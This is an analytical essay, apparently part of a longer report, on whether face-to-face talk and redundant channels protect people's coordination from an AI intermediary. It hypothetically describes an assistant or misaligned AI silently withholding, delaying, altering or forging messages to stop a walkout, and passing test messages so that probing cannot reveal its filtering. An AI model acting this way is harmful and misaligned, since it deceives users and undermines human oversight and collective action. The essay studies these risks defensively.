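# Offline contact and competing channels as limits on AI control over human coordination

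## The worry about a single AI intermediary and the reply that people have other channels

An AI intermediary is an AI system that sorts, summarises, rewrites, answers or sends messages between people. Email assistants, meeting summarisers and the personal agents that technology companies began selling to the public in 2026 all do some of this work. An intermediary's controller is whoever or whatever decides how it behaves. The controller may be the company that runs it, an official with power over that company, or the AI itself if it is misaligned (pursuing objectives its developers did not intend). One worry in AI safety is that a controller could use the intermediary to stop people from acting together, including against the AI. The obvious reply is that people can still meet, phone, ask another company's AI or consult a record. How far these alternatives protect people depends on what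 information each can carry, who else has power over it, and whether anyone uses it in time.

### A filter at Microsoft, and what an assistant could add

In May 2025, Microsoft employees who were protesting against the company's contracts with the Israeli military noticed that some of their emails were not arriving. The Intercept (2025), which reviewed internal communications, reported that messages from company accounts containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" reached colleagues many hours late or never. Messages with the word "Palestinian" went through, as did messages that deliberately misspelt "Palestine". Microsoft confirmed the block. Its spokesperson said that tens of thousands of employees had received politically focused emails over the previous couple of days, and that the company was trying to spare those who had not opted in to such discussions. Nolan (2025),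 in *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’*, reported that the protest group, No Azure for Apartheid, publicised the restrictions in a social media post. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service.)

The pattern of blocked and delivered messages suggests a simple keyword rule rather than an AI system. Because the rule was crude, employees could more easily work out what it blocked by sending test messages. A language model in its place could judge what a message was about, so misspelling a word would not get past it. It could also deliver any message that looked like a test, so that testing would not reveal what it blocked.

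Suppose staff at a large employer are organising in late 2026, when an AI assistant handles their mail, calendar and chat. One of them writes to forty colleagues to propose a walkout at noon on Thursday, which makes sense only if thirty join. As the intermediary, the assistant could read, withhold, delay, alter or forge that message.

An AI intermediary has to read a message to sort or summarise it, so its controller can learn who proposed a walkout and to whom. Employers already look for this kind of information. In testimony to the US House education and workforce committee, Steffens described corporations that routinely scan workers' email for terms that might indicate union organising. *Who's Got the Power?* (2026), a white paper from the US privacy organisation EPIC, uses the term "algorithmic unionbusting" for the use of workplace technology to identify, coerce or oust organisers. AI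 tools give employers more material to read. In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, Illingworth (2026) describes how Microsoft's compliance software audits every exchange with the company's Copilot assistant and copies prompts and answers into a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search. However, Illingworth notes that nobody has yet shown an employer disciplining a worker over what they typed into such a tool.

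The assistant could undermine the walkout without withholding the organiser's message from everyone. If the message reaches only twenty-five of the forty colleagues, the organiser will probably take the silence of the other fifteen for refusal. The assistant could also leave the message out of a summary of the morning's mail, and a colleague who reads only the summary would miss it. Delay is even harder to detect because it looks like ordinary slowness, and a message that arrives at two o'clock on Thursday is too late for a walkout at noon that day.

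An AI intermediary alters a message when it changes what the message conveys, for instance by telling half the recipients that the walkout is on Friday, or by turning "we will" into "some of us are considering". It forges a message when it sends words that the supposed sender neither wrote nor approved, such as a polite refusal in a colleague's name. Both misuse abilities that are part of the service itself. The standard definition of AI-mediated communication, which *Filter Babel* (2026) quotes, covers an agent that works for a communicator by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". An assistant uses the same ability whether it drafts a reply with its user's approval or forges one.

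A fault in the assistant can produce the same result without anyone directing it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how one person's assistant affects other people, reports that shared assistants were sometimes still influenced by tentative information after a group had revised it. If the organisers move the walkout to Friday and the assistant keeps telling people it is on Thursday, those people cannot tell whether this is an error or sabotage.

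The walkout is an example of coordination, in which several people act together on a plan that works only if enough of them take part. Each employee will walk out only if they expect at least twenty-nine others to do so, and those others are making the same calculation. Coordination is much easier when the plan is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. To prevent the walkout, a controller therefore only has to keep enough people doubtful that thirty will come. A few missing or lukewarm replies may be enough, so it does not have to stop every message.

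### Where the worry comes from

The agents that could become a single intermediary are new. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists Muse, Dots, Duet, Spark, Copilot and Grok Bot as mass-market products, and dates the major AI companies' wave of releases to the middle of 2026. These agents act for their users as well as answering questions. Colville, a critic of concentration in this market, says the companies want to build a "universal digital intermediary", one assistant through which people shop, book holidays, follow the news, deal with government services and communicate with friends, family and communities. Most people's messages do not yet pass through any single assistant.

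The idea of an AI that would exploit such a position is older than the products. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, described highly capable agents that work to gain and keep power in conflict with humans who do not want them to succeed. Carlsmith's argument concerns power in general, not control of communication, but such an agent would have an obvious reason to keep its opponents from organising. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) analyses misleading or manipulative communication by an AI that could sway human decisions and so compromise the oversight or governance of AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat loss of coordination as one way a local failure can grow into a catastrophe, since a society may keep its equipment, expertise and knowledge but lose the ability to mobilise them. The worry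 about intermediaries combines these ideas and adds an AI that can impersonate or silence other people as well as speak for itself.

Experts' assessments of how close AI systems are to such behaviour changed during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios, in which they operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, described capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as a major practical challenge for safety testing and as early warnings of such scenarios.

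Interfering with people's coordination may not require anything so advanced. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a group that cannot come together to choose a goal has already lost some control, whether or not an AI has gained any. Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses. The Microsoft case gives this limited support, since a filter based on a list of words was enough to disrupt an internal campaign for a time.

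### Deliberate obstruction and slow drift

In all the cases above except the assistant's honest mistake, a controller interferes with messages on purpose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any "deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". Companies, states and individuals adopt AI because it is useful and because their competitors do. The economy, government and culture come to depend less on human participation, and people's influence over all three declines, even if every message arrives intact. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and coordinate to stop this, because the pressures on each part of society strengthen the pressures on the others.

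Three works suggest how drift could affect coordination. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) warns that if AI takes over scheduling and communication, people may lose practice in making requests and promises, repairing breakdowns and holding one another to account. *Filter Babel* considers the possibility that each person will receive media that nobody else sees, which would leave groups with less in common to organise around. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows in simulated grid worlds that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence while helping its user, even without malicious intent.

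An AI intermediary's influence on who talks to whom can also be good. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could move between discussion groups while an AI helped them write. When the AI helped them relate to others, conversation in groups of mixed opinion stayed more positive, and participants sorted themselves less by opinion. Participants sent more messages when the AI helped them express themselves as individuals, but there was no comparable change in who grouped with whom. Writing assistance can therefore reshape a social network even when every message is delivered, and the effect depends on how the assistance is designed.

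*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar distinction for emergency planning between adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, and accidental loss. Accidental loss includes the case where people have become so dependent on AI systems that they cannot collectively decide to shut them off. Gruetzemacher argues that an adversary adapts to whatever people do against it, whereas accidental dynamics stop once people break the links between the systems involved.

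The usefulness of other channels also depends on whether the threat is deliberate obstruction or drift. Against deliberate obstruction, a second channel helps only if the controller cannot follow people onto it. Under drift, the second channel may be freely available, but nobody sees a reason to use it. Both can also happen at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make coordination harder, and a state with that influence could also obstruct coordination on purpose.

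### The reply as an argument

Told about the forty colleagues and their walkout, most people would point out that the staff could talk in the canteen. A channel is any way for information to get from one person to another, including meeting in person and reading a stored record, and employees of a large firm have plenty. Set out in full, the reply has five premises:

1. People have channels besides the intermediary.
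2. Those channels are independent of it.
3. They can carry what coordination needs.
4. People will turn to them in time.
5. All this will stay true.

It follows that a controller with command of only one intermediary faces friction, meaning extra effort, delay or uncertainty that makes control harder but not impossible. To stop the walkout, it would have to interfere in the canteen and on the phone too, or risk two colleagues comparing notes and catching it. Even with those other channels, the staff might organise a week late or with too few people, and a patient controller might accept the occasional failure. Gruetzemacher draws on security research with a similarly limited aim, which is to push even a superintelligent system towards methods that carry a significant chance of failure or detection.

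Premises 2, 3 and 4 must all hold for the same channel, or for a set of channels that people can combine. Staff might be able to talk in the canteen without using the employer's software, but reach only six people that way. The staff directory reaches everyone, but it belongs to the employer. Having one independent channel and another with wide reach does not show that the staff can organise.

Premise 1 is that people have redundant channels, meaning more than they need when all of them work. It is the easiest of the five premises to accept, but how many channels are enough depends on the plan and on how the channels fail. The section on how many independent channels people need covers this question.

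Channels are independent when no single controller or fault can corrupt them together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that appear separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or information sources, so their apparent number matters less than what they depend on. Mail, chat and calendar managed by one assistant count as a single channel by this test. Independence can also be partial. Steffens described employers that use cameras, key cards and GPS to spot groups of workers gathering for discussion. Such an employer cannot change what the workers say to each other, but it knows that they met. A trusted channel is one that its users know is outside the controller's reach. If they are not sure, they may hesitate to say anything risky on it, even when it is independent.

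Channels differ in what they can carry, which is the subject of premise 3. To organize the walkout, workers need a time and place, confidence about who is speaking, and some assurance that others will come. They can use a copy of the employment contract to settle whether a walkout is a breach, but not to find out who else is going. The sections on face-to-face talk, phone calls, rival companies' AI and institutional records test premises 2 and 3 for each channel.

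Premise 4 is about behaviour. The Microsoft employees noticed the block and turned to social media, but they were already suspicious and could see that their emails were not arriving. Someone whose assistant ranks a message low has no similar sign that anything is wrong. The section on whether people switch channels covers both situations.

The last premise concerns time and is covered in the later sections on convenience and network effects and on market concentration. A channel has a network effect when its value to each user rises with the number of other users, so as people leave, it becomes less worth keeping for those who stay. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to make AI systems increasingly hard to avoid once much of social life runs through them. Multi-homing, which means using two or more competing services for the same purpose, could slow the process. So could interoperability,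 which lets users of one service reach users of another. An employee could then drop the company's assistant without losing touch with the thirty-nine colleagues who keep it.

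## How many independent channels people need

The number of channels people need depends on what they want to do. Detecting tampering with a message takes fewer channels than recovering the original, and keeping the message secret can take even more. Computer scientists have proved exact numbers for each aim. Engineers who study why backup systems fail together have found that extra channels often protect people less than their number suggests.

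### Thresholds for detecting, recovering and hiding a message

Suppose the organiser of the walkout and one colleague share n channels, and a controller can read and replace anything on up to k of them. The two employees know k, but not which channels the controller holds. In *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission*, Dolev, Dwork and colleagues (1993) worked out how many channels people need to communicate reliably and in secret under these conditions. Their results hold even if the controller has unlimited computing power and knows the method the employees are using.

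| Aim | Channels needed | If the controller holds 1 | If the controller holds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tampering | more than k | 2 | 3 |
| Recover the true message | more than 2k | 3 | 5 |
| Recover it and keep it secret, with replies | more than 2k | 3 | 5 |
| Recover it and keep it secret, without replies | more than 3k | 4 | 7 |

The organiser makes tampering detectable by sending the same message on every channel. Unless the controller holds them all, at least one true copy arrives and contradicts any altered one. If the colleague expects a copy on every channel, a missing one is also a warning. However, a colleague who reads "Thursday" in an email and "Friday" in a text message knows that something is wrong but not which day is correct.

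With 2k+1 channels, the colleague can recover the true message by majority vote, because the controller can corrupt at most k copies, which leaves k+1 true ones. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited*, by Desmedt and Wang, describes this method. With only 2k channels, the vote can tie. If two channels carry "Thursday" and two carry "Friday", the colleague can't tell whether the organiser wrote Thursday and the controller changed the second pair, or the organiser wrote Friday and the controller changed the first. Asking for confirmation does not help, because the controller can also fake the answers on its two channels. The paper cites a theorem by Franklin and Wright that, with 2k channels, no method can guarantee a chance of error below ½(1 − 1/M), where M is the number of possible messages. This limit is close to ½ when M is large.

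Secrecy is harder because the sender can't put the whole message on any channel the controller might hold. *Secure Message Transmission in the Presence of a Fully Generalised Adversary* (Dowden, 2015) gives a method that works with 3k+1 channels and no replies. The sender turns the message into a number m, picks a random polynomial p(x) of degree k with p(0) = m, and sends p(1) on the first channel, p(2) on the second and so on.

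When k is 1, the polynomial is a straight line. If the message is 12, for noon, and the random slope is 3, the four channels carry 15, 18, 21 and 24. A controller that reads only the 21 learns nothing about the message, because a line runs from that point to every possible starting value. The proof uses remainders after division by a large prime, which makes every starting value equally likely. If the controller changes 21 to 23, only the other three points still lie on one line, and the colleague can follow it back to 12. With only the first three channels, the colleague would have 15, 18 and 23. Each pair of these points gives a different line, and the lines lead back to 12, 11 and 8, so the colleague could not tell which was the time of the walkout.

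The same reasoning works for larger k. The true polynomial passes through at least 2k+1 of the 3k+1 points that arrive. A false polynomial can match at most k unaltered points, because two different polynomials of degree k agree in at most k places. Even if it also matches all k altered points, it passes through only 2k points in total.

If the colleague can reply, three channels are enough for an organiser to send a secret past a controller that holds one of them. Suppose the message is 12. The colleague chooses a random line, such as one with starting value 5 and slope 2, and sends the organiser 7, 9 and 11, one on each channel. If the numbers that arrive lie on a line, the controller has changed nothing, since one altered point would break the line. The organiser then works out the starting value, 5, adds it to the message and sends 17 on all three channels. The colleague subtracts 5 to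 get 12. A controller that saw only 9 and 17 cannot work out the 5.

If the numbers do not lie on a line, the organiser sends them all back on every channel. The colleague recovers them by majority vote, sees which number was changed and stops using the channel that carried it. The two have revealed some random numbers but no part of the message, and can start again on the two good channels. This exchange can take several rounds when k is larger. Dowden reports that two rounds are always enough with a more elaborate method. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission in Two Rounds* (Spini and Zémor, 2016) gives a simpler two-round method.

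A channel that runs only from the colleague to the organiser can also help. Desmedt and Wang prove that if the two accept a small chance of error, up to k of the 2k+1 channels can run in this direction. For k = 1, that means two channels out and one back. The organiser splits the message into two random parts and sends one on each outgoing channel, along with a way to check the other part. If a check fails, the controller must hold one of the outgoing channels, so the return channel is safe. The colleague uses it to report everything that arrived. The organiser can then tell which outgoing channel the controller doesn't hold and resends the message on it.

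All these thresholds assume that the controller can read and alter every channel it holds, but many real controllers can read more channels than they can alter. An employer's compliance software, for example, may copy messages from several services without being able to change them. According to Dowden, if a controller can alter d channels and read l, people need more than 2d + l channels to send secret messages without replies. If an employer reads three channels and can alter one of them, people would therefore need six channels, compared with ten if it could alter all three. If it can alter none, one channel it cannot read is enough. The organiser adds a random number to the message, sends the result on the monitored channels and sends the random number on the unmonitored one.

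### Counting controllers instead of channels

*Homogeneous Faults, Colored Edge Graphs, and Cover Free Families* (Wang and Desmedt, 2012) models channels that are not independent by giving each link in a network a colour for the technology it depends on. All the links of one colour can fail at once, for example when a worm disables every router of one brand. The network's resilience therefore depends on how many colours it can lose before two people lose touch. Wang and Desmedt expect a typical network to have fewer than five kinds of device, so this number is often small.

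Their results also give the number of contacts a group needs. Suppose an organiser and forty colleagues have email, phone and conversation, and any one of these may stop working. Contacting every colleague in two ways would take eighty contacts. Wang and Desmedt's design needs only sixty, the smallest number possible if each pair of people shares at most one link. The organiser puts the colleagues into twenty pairs, emails one member of each pair, phones the other and asks the two to talk. If email or phones fail, the colleague who still got the message tells the other. If the two cannot meet, both have already heard from the organiser. For the group to survive the loss of any two channels, each channel would have to connect all forty-one people by itself, which takes at least 120 contacts.

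That design protects the group against channels going silent, but a controller may also lie. Dowden models this with a general adversary structure, which is a list of sets of channels. The controller may hold any one of these sets, and the sets can differ in size. If recipients can reply, secret messages are possible as long as no two sets together cover every channel. Without replies, no three sets may together cover every channel.

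Suppose two people have five channels:

1. email
2. text messages
3. a group chat
4. a landline
5. handwritten notes

One phone assistant handles channels 1, 2 and 3, the phone company runs the landline (4), and a friend carries the notes (5). If at most one of these controllers is hostile, the list is {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5}.

A simple majority vote can now give the wrong answer. If the assistant changes Thursday to Friday, Friday wins three votes to two. The colleague should instead ask who could have caused the disagreement, which in effect gives each controller one vote. If Friday were true, a single controller would have had to falsify both the landline call and the note, and no set on the list contains both. The assistant alone could have falsified the other three, so Thursday is true.

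Any two sets on this list leave at least one channel uncovered, so the two people can exchange secrets if both can reply. All three sets together cover every channel, so secrecy without replies is impossible. A sixth app on the same phone would not change this, because the assistant would control it too. A conversation in the canteen, which none of the three controls, would make secrecy possible even without replies.

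A merger or a new feature can also reduce protection even when every channel keeps working. If the phone company starts routing landline calls through the same assistant, the list becomes {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}. Because these two sets together cover all the channels, the colleague can no longer tell whether the assistant or the friend is lying, though the colleague can still notice a contradiction. The same happens if one official can give orders to both the assistant's maker and the phone company.

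### What one trusted channel adds

The thresholds are high because people do not know which channels are honest. They need fewer channels if they know that a particular one is honest. If the organiser and a colleague meet in a place they know the controller cannot reach, they can agree on the time of the walkout there. They can also use the meeting to secure later messages on channels they do not trust.

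When they meet, the two people can agree on two random numbers, a and b, which will let them detect changes to a later message. The organiser writes the message as a number, M, and sends it with a tag, which is the remainder after dividing aM + b by a prime number. With a = 7, b = 20 and the prime 101, the message 12 gives 104, so its tag is 3. To change the message to 13, a controller would have to change the tag to 10. It cannot work that out without knowing a, and all 101 possible values of a fit the message and tag it saw. Its chance of guessing correctly is one in 101, and the two people can make that chance as small as they want by choosing a larger prime. Desmedt and Wang use tags of this kind in their proofs. Each pair of numbers is good for only one message, because a controller could calculate both numbers from two tagged messages.

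With a shared key, the colleague can check each copy separately instead of taking a vote among them. One true copy is enough, so the number of channels needed drops from more than 2k to more than k. If the assistant handles email, texts, chat and the landline, the colleague could still believe a tagged handwritten note even if all four contradicted it.

Messaging apps with end-to-end encryption offer a more convenient version. The two phones exchange keys over the internet, and each displays a code calculated from both keys. A controller in the middle would have to give each phone a false key, so the two codes would differ. The two people can check by comparing screens when they meet or by reading the codes aloud over the phone, although cloned voices weaken the phone check. Once the organiser has verified forty colleagues this way, the organiser can vouch for any two of them to each other,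 which saves those two a meeting if both trust the organiser.

People can also compare messages on a channel that everyone can overhear but nobody can alter, such as an announcement in a full canteen. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2009), in *On Optimal Secure Message Transmission by Public Discussion*, show that with such a channel, sending a secret message takes more than k ordinary channels instead of more than 2k, where k is the number the controller holds, if people accept a tiny chance of error. The two people send each other random numbers on the ordinary channels, then use the public channel to check which ones arrived unchanged. They discard the altered numbers and combine the rest to hide the message. One channel outside the controller's hold is enough, because the controller then lacks one of the combined numbers. Shi and colleagues prove that when the controller holds half or more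 of the ordinary channels, this takes at least three rounds of messages, two of them on the public channel.

A shared key does not get a blocked message delivered or hide who is talking to whom. It also does not protect messages from an assistant that reads them on the device before encryption or after decryption.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods based on different mathematics. They did not name the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography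 is affected. These are two of the main methods for exchanging keys and signing messages. A few days later, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, which many messaging services use.

Advances in codebreaking do not weaken Dolev and colleagues' methods, which do not assume that any calculation is too hard for the controller. The same is true of tags made from random numbers that two people exchange in person. Matching codes in a messaging app, however, show only that both phones have the right keys. If the app's encryption has been broken, a controller could read the messages even though the codes match.

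In the notice Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to decrypt later. The walkout's time and place stop being secret at noon on Thursday, but the names of its planners could matter to an employer for years.

Users have a practical remedy in most cases. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, note that better algorithms already exist and advise people to keep their software up to date. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that the best measure of an organisation's readiness is how quickly it can replace an algorithm, rather than how much it trusts any particular one.

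### When several channels fail for the same reason

Channels can also fail when nobody is attacking them, and the chance of losing all of them at once depends heavily on what they share. Suppose each of three channels has a 10% chance of failing when someone needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The chance is higher for three apps on the same phone, because one flat battery can disable them all.

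Engineers call this a common cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the shared property that exposes several parts to that cause. In one of their examples, two pressure sensors use the same pipe connection, so a single blockage can disable both. They list shared software, maintenance staff, procedures and location among the coupling factors. Two messaging services in the same data centre share a location, even if rival companies run them.

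The most common way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides failures into two types. A fraction β comes from causes that all the channels share, and the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, the chance that all n fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that a shared cause disables all the channels. The second is the chance that they all fail for separate reasons. With p = 0.1, n = 3 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.0007. The total is about 0.011, roughly eleven times the risk with fully independent channels. The table gives the total for other values of n and β, with p kept at 0.1.

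| Number of channels | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |

Adding channels reduces only the second term. When a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the risk never falls below 0.01, however many channels people add. Replacing one of three apps with a channel that does not depend on the phone would therefore help more than installing a fourth and fifth app.

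Nobody has measured β for the ways colleagues reach one another. Engineers often estimate it from checklists, and Rausand and Lundteigen report that the one in a leading international safety standard gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. An older checklist gives values as high as 30%. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, which is too pessimistic if the cause would disable only some. The formula can be far too optimistic against a deliberate controller, because the controller can interfere with all its channels at once, at the moment that matters most. The list of sets is a better guide in that case.

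Channels from different makers may still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson studied a similar problem in software by testing whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Some safety-critical systems ran several such versions and accepted the majority's answer, and the expected gain in reliability depended on that independence.

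Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification, nine at one and eighteen at the other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

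The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in only about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed turned up at both universities, so learning the same habits from the same teachers alone does not explain them. Some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone. Four programmers compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

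Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small program, and they concluded only that writing several versions might add less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the technique criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that testing cannot establish independence for systems that must almost never fail.

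The question has become practical again because language models have made programs much easier to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program.

The experiment suggests that different ownership of two channels is only weak evidence that their errors are independent. Assistants from two companies might both summarise "noon on Thursday, unless the talks succeed" as "noon on Thursday", because a condition at the end of a sentence is easy to drop. The section on asking a rival company's AI discusses how often AI models make the same mistakes in practice.

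### What the models leave out

Anyone using the thresholds has to assume a limit on what the controller holds. Dolev and colleagues' results require a maximum value of k, and Dowden's require a complete list of the possible sets. An employee deciding whether to trust a text message has neither, and may not know that two services rent the same servers or that a colleague's phone has an assistant switched on. If more channels are corrupted than the employee assumed, the majority vote may give the wrong answer with no sign of error.

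Timing is also simpler in the models than in an office. Shi and colleagues assume that communication happens in rounds and that every message arrives before the next round starts, so a message that hasn't arrived by then is clearly missing. An office has no rounds, so a blocked text looks the same as a late one.

The basic results also concern one honest sender and one honest receiver. A walkout needs at least thirty people to act, and one of them may be reporting to the employer. Adding channels can make delivery more reliable without making the plan common knowledge.

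Above all, the methods work only if people compare what arrives on different channels. In the models, the receiver always does this because it is part of the method, but in ordinary life someone who has read an email about a walkout has little reason to phone and check the day. If that person reads only the email, five independent channels protect them no better than one.

A large group may not need every member to be careful. Suppose each of the forty colleagues has a 5% chance of checking the organiser's message on a second, honest channel. If the controller changes the day for all forty, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. That person could warn the others. If the controller changes it for only three people, the chance falls to about 14%. It would be lower still if the controller picked three who rarely check, and an assistant that handles their messages would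 be well placed to know who they are.

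## Talking face to face

When the organiser of the walkout speaks to a colleague across a canteen table, no software carries the words, so the assistant cannot delay the proposal, leave it out of a summary or change Thursday to Friday. The colleague also knows who is speaking. It is easy to send an email in someone else's name, but very hard to fake the body, voice and memories of a person the colleague has worked beside for years. In 2021 Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, sketched a pessimistic near future in which bots were so convincing that people protected themselves mainly by doubting that anyone they hadn't met in person was real.

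If the organiser addresses the whole canteen, all forty colleagues hear the plan and see one another hearing it, so it becomes common knowledge as soon as it is said. Private messages cannot make the plan common knowledge if any of them might go missing.

### Why messages leave room for doubt

A puzzle called the Two Generals' Problem explains why. Two armies camp on either side of a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone will lose badly. The generals can communicate only by sending messengers through the valley, where the enemy may capture them.

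The first general sends word to attack at nine, but doesn't dare attack without knowing whether the messenger got through. The second general sends back a confirmation, but then can't be sure it arrived. If the first general acknowledges the confirmation, the first general becomes unsure again, because each extra messenger only changes which general is unsure.

In 1975 Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published a proof that no system of messages solves the problem. (Their version had gangsters instead of generals.) Suppose some system does work, so that both generals sometimes attack and neither ever attacks alone. Of all the cases in which both attack, take the one where the fewest messengers get through. The general who sent the last of these messengers can't tell whether he arrived, and so will attack either way. If the enemy had captured that messenger, the other general would therefore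 still have had to attack. Both would then have attacked with one fewer messenger getting through, which contradicts the choice of the case with the fewest. The only exception is if both generals attack without any message at all, and then the second general would not know when to attack.

Real generals would accept a small risk. If they send ten messengers and each has an even chance of getting through, the chance that none does is about one in a thousand. This assumes that the enemy catches each messenger independently, but an assistant that handles all of the organiser's mail can block every message.

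In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that a small doubt of this kind can stop people from acting, however many confirmations they exchange. To set his electronic mail game in the same office, suppose the organiser and one colleague want to walk out only if talks with the employer have failed. There is a 40% chance that they have, and only the organiser learns the result. Someone who walks out alone loses 2. If the talks have failed, each gains 1 when both walk out, and someone who stays at work gains and loses nothing. If the talks have succeeded, both are better off at work.

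When the talks fail, the organiser's computer automatically emails the colleague. The colleague's computer automatically confirms, the organiser's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each person sees only how many emails their own computer has sent. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. If the talks have succeeded, the organiser's computer sends nothing and the organiser stays at work.
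2. A colleague who has received nothing considers two explanations. Either the talks succeeded (60%), or they failed and the first email got lost (10% of 40%, or 4%). Success is fifteen times as likely, so the colleague stays at work.
3. Suppose the organiser's computer has sent one email and received no confirmation. Either the email got lost (10%), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (10% of 90%, or 9%). There is therefore a 53% chance that the colleague received nothing and will stay at work. Even if the colleague would walk out in the other case, the organiser can expect to lose about 0.58 on average by walking out, so the organiser stays too.
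4. A colleague who received the first email, but no reply to the confirmation, does the same sum. There is a 53% chance that the confirmation got lost, which would leave the organiser in the position described in step 3. The colleague stays at work.

The same argument applies to the next email and every one after it. After fifty emails, both people know that the talks have failed, and each knows that the other knows, but neither walks out. More reliable email does not help, because even if only one email in a million went missing, an unanswered email would still be slightly more likely to have got lost than to have arrived and had its reply lost.

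Most people would not reason this far, and would probably walk out after two or three confirmations. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) observes that people ordinarily coordinate by rules of thumb and never reach the theoretical ideal. Even so, the game helps explain why a controller might stop the walkout just by failing to deliver a few replies.

### What a public gathering adds

People who meet in person don't have to wonder whether their last message arrived. The political scientist Michael Chwe, in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, describes a soap opera that affected villagers only when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings, where each person knew that others were hearing it too. Chwe also uses common knowledge to explain why people so often gather in inward-facing circles, where they can make eye contact and check that everyone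 else is paying attention. His examples include prehistoric ritual buildings in the southwestern United States, the seating in some American city halls and the festivals of the French Revolution.

Experiments support this account. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, asked people to choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a potentially higher one, which they would receive only if the partner also chose to work together. More people chose to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger told both, or when each learned them separately.

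In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) looked at the reasoning behind such choices. They showed 57 people cartoons in which two library guards see a student spill coffee. In one version the guards are in the open and can see each other, and in another, bookshelves hide them from each other. Participants then considered a sentence of the form "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realizes", extended to eighteen levels. Nobody could follow it, but 89.5% agreed that a guard in the open would be justified in believing it, compared with 17.5% when the guards were hidden from each other. People seem to treat a public event as common knowledge without working through the levels.

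Participants also made mistakes in the other direction. When the guards could not see each other, neither had any reason to think that the other knew about the spill. Participants still rated their confidence that one guard held such beliefs at 30 to 36 out of 100. An employee who reads the organiser's email alone could likewise assume that all forty colleagues have read it, and then walk out with only eleven others.

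In the canteen, the organiser can ask for a show of hands. If thirty hands go up, everyone present can count them, so the employer's assistant cannot hide the vote from them. Some people who raise a hand may still stay at their desks on Thursday.

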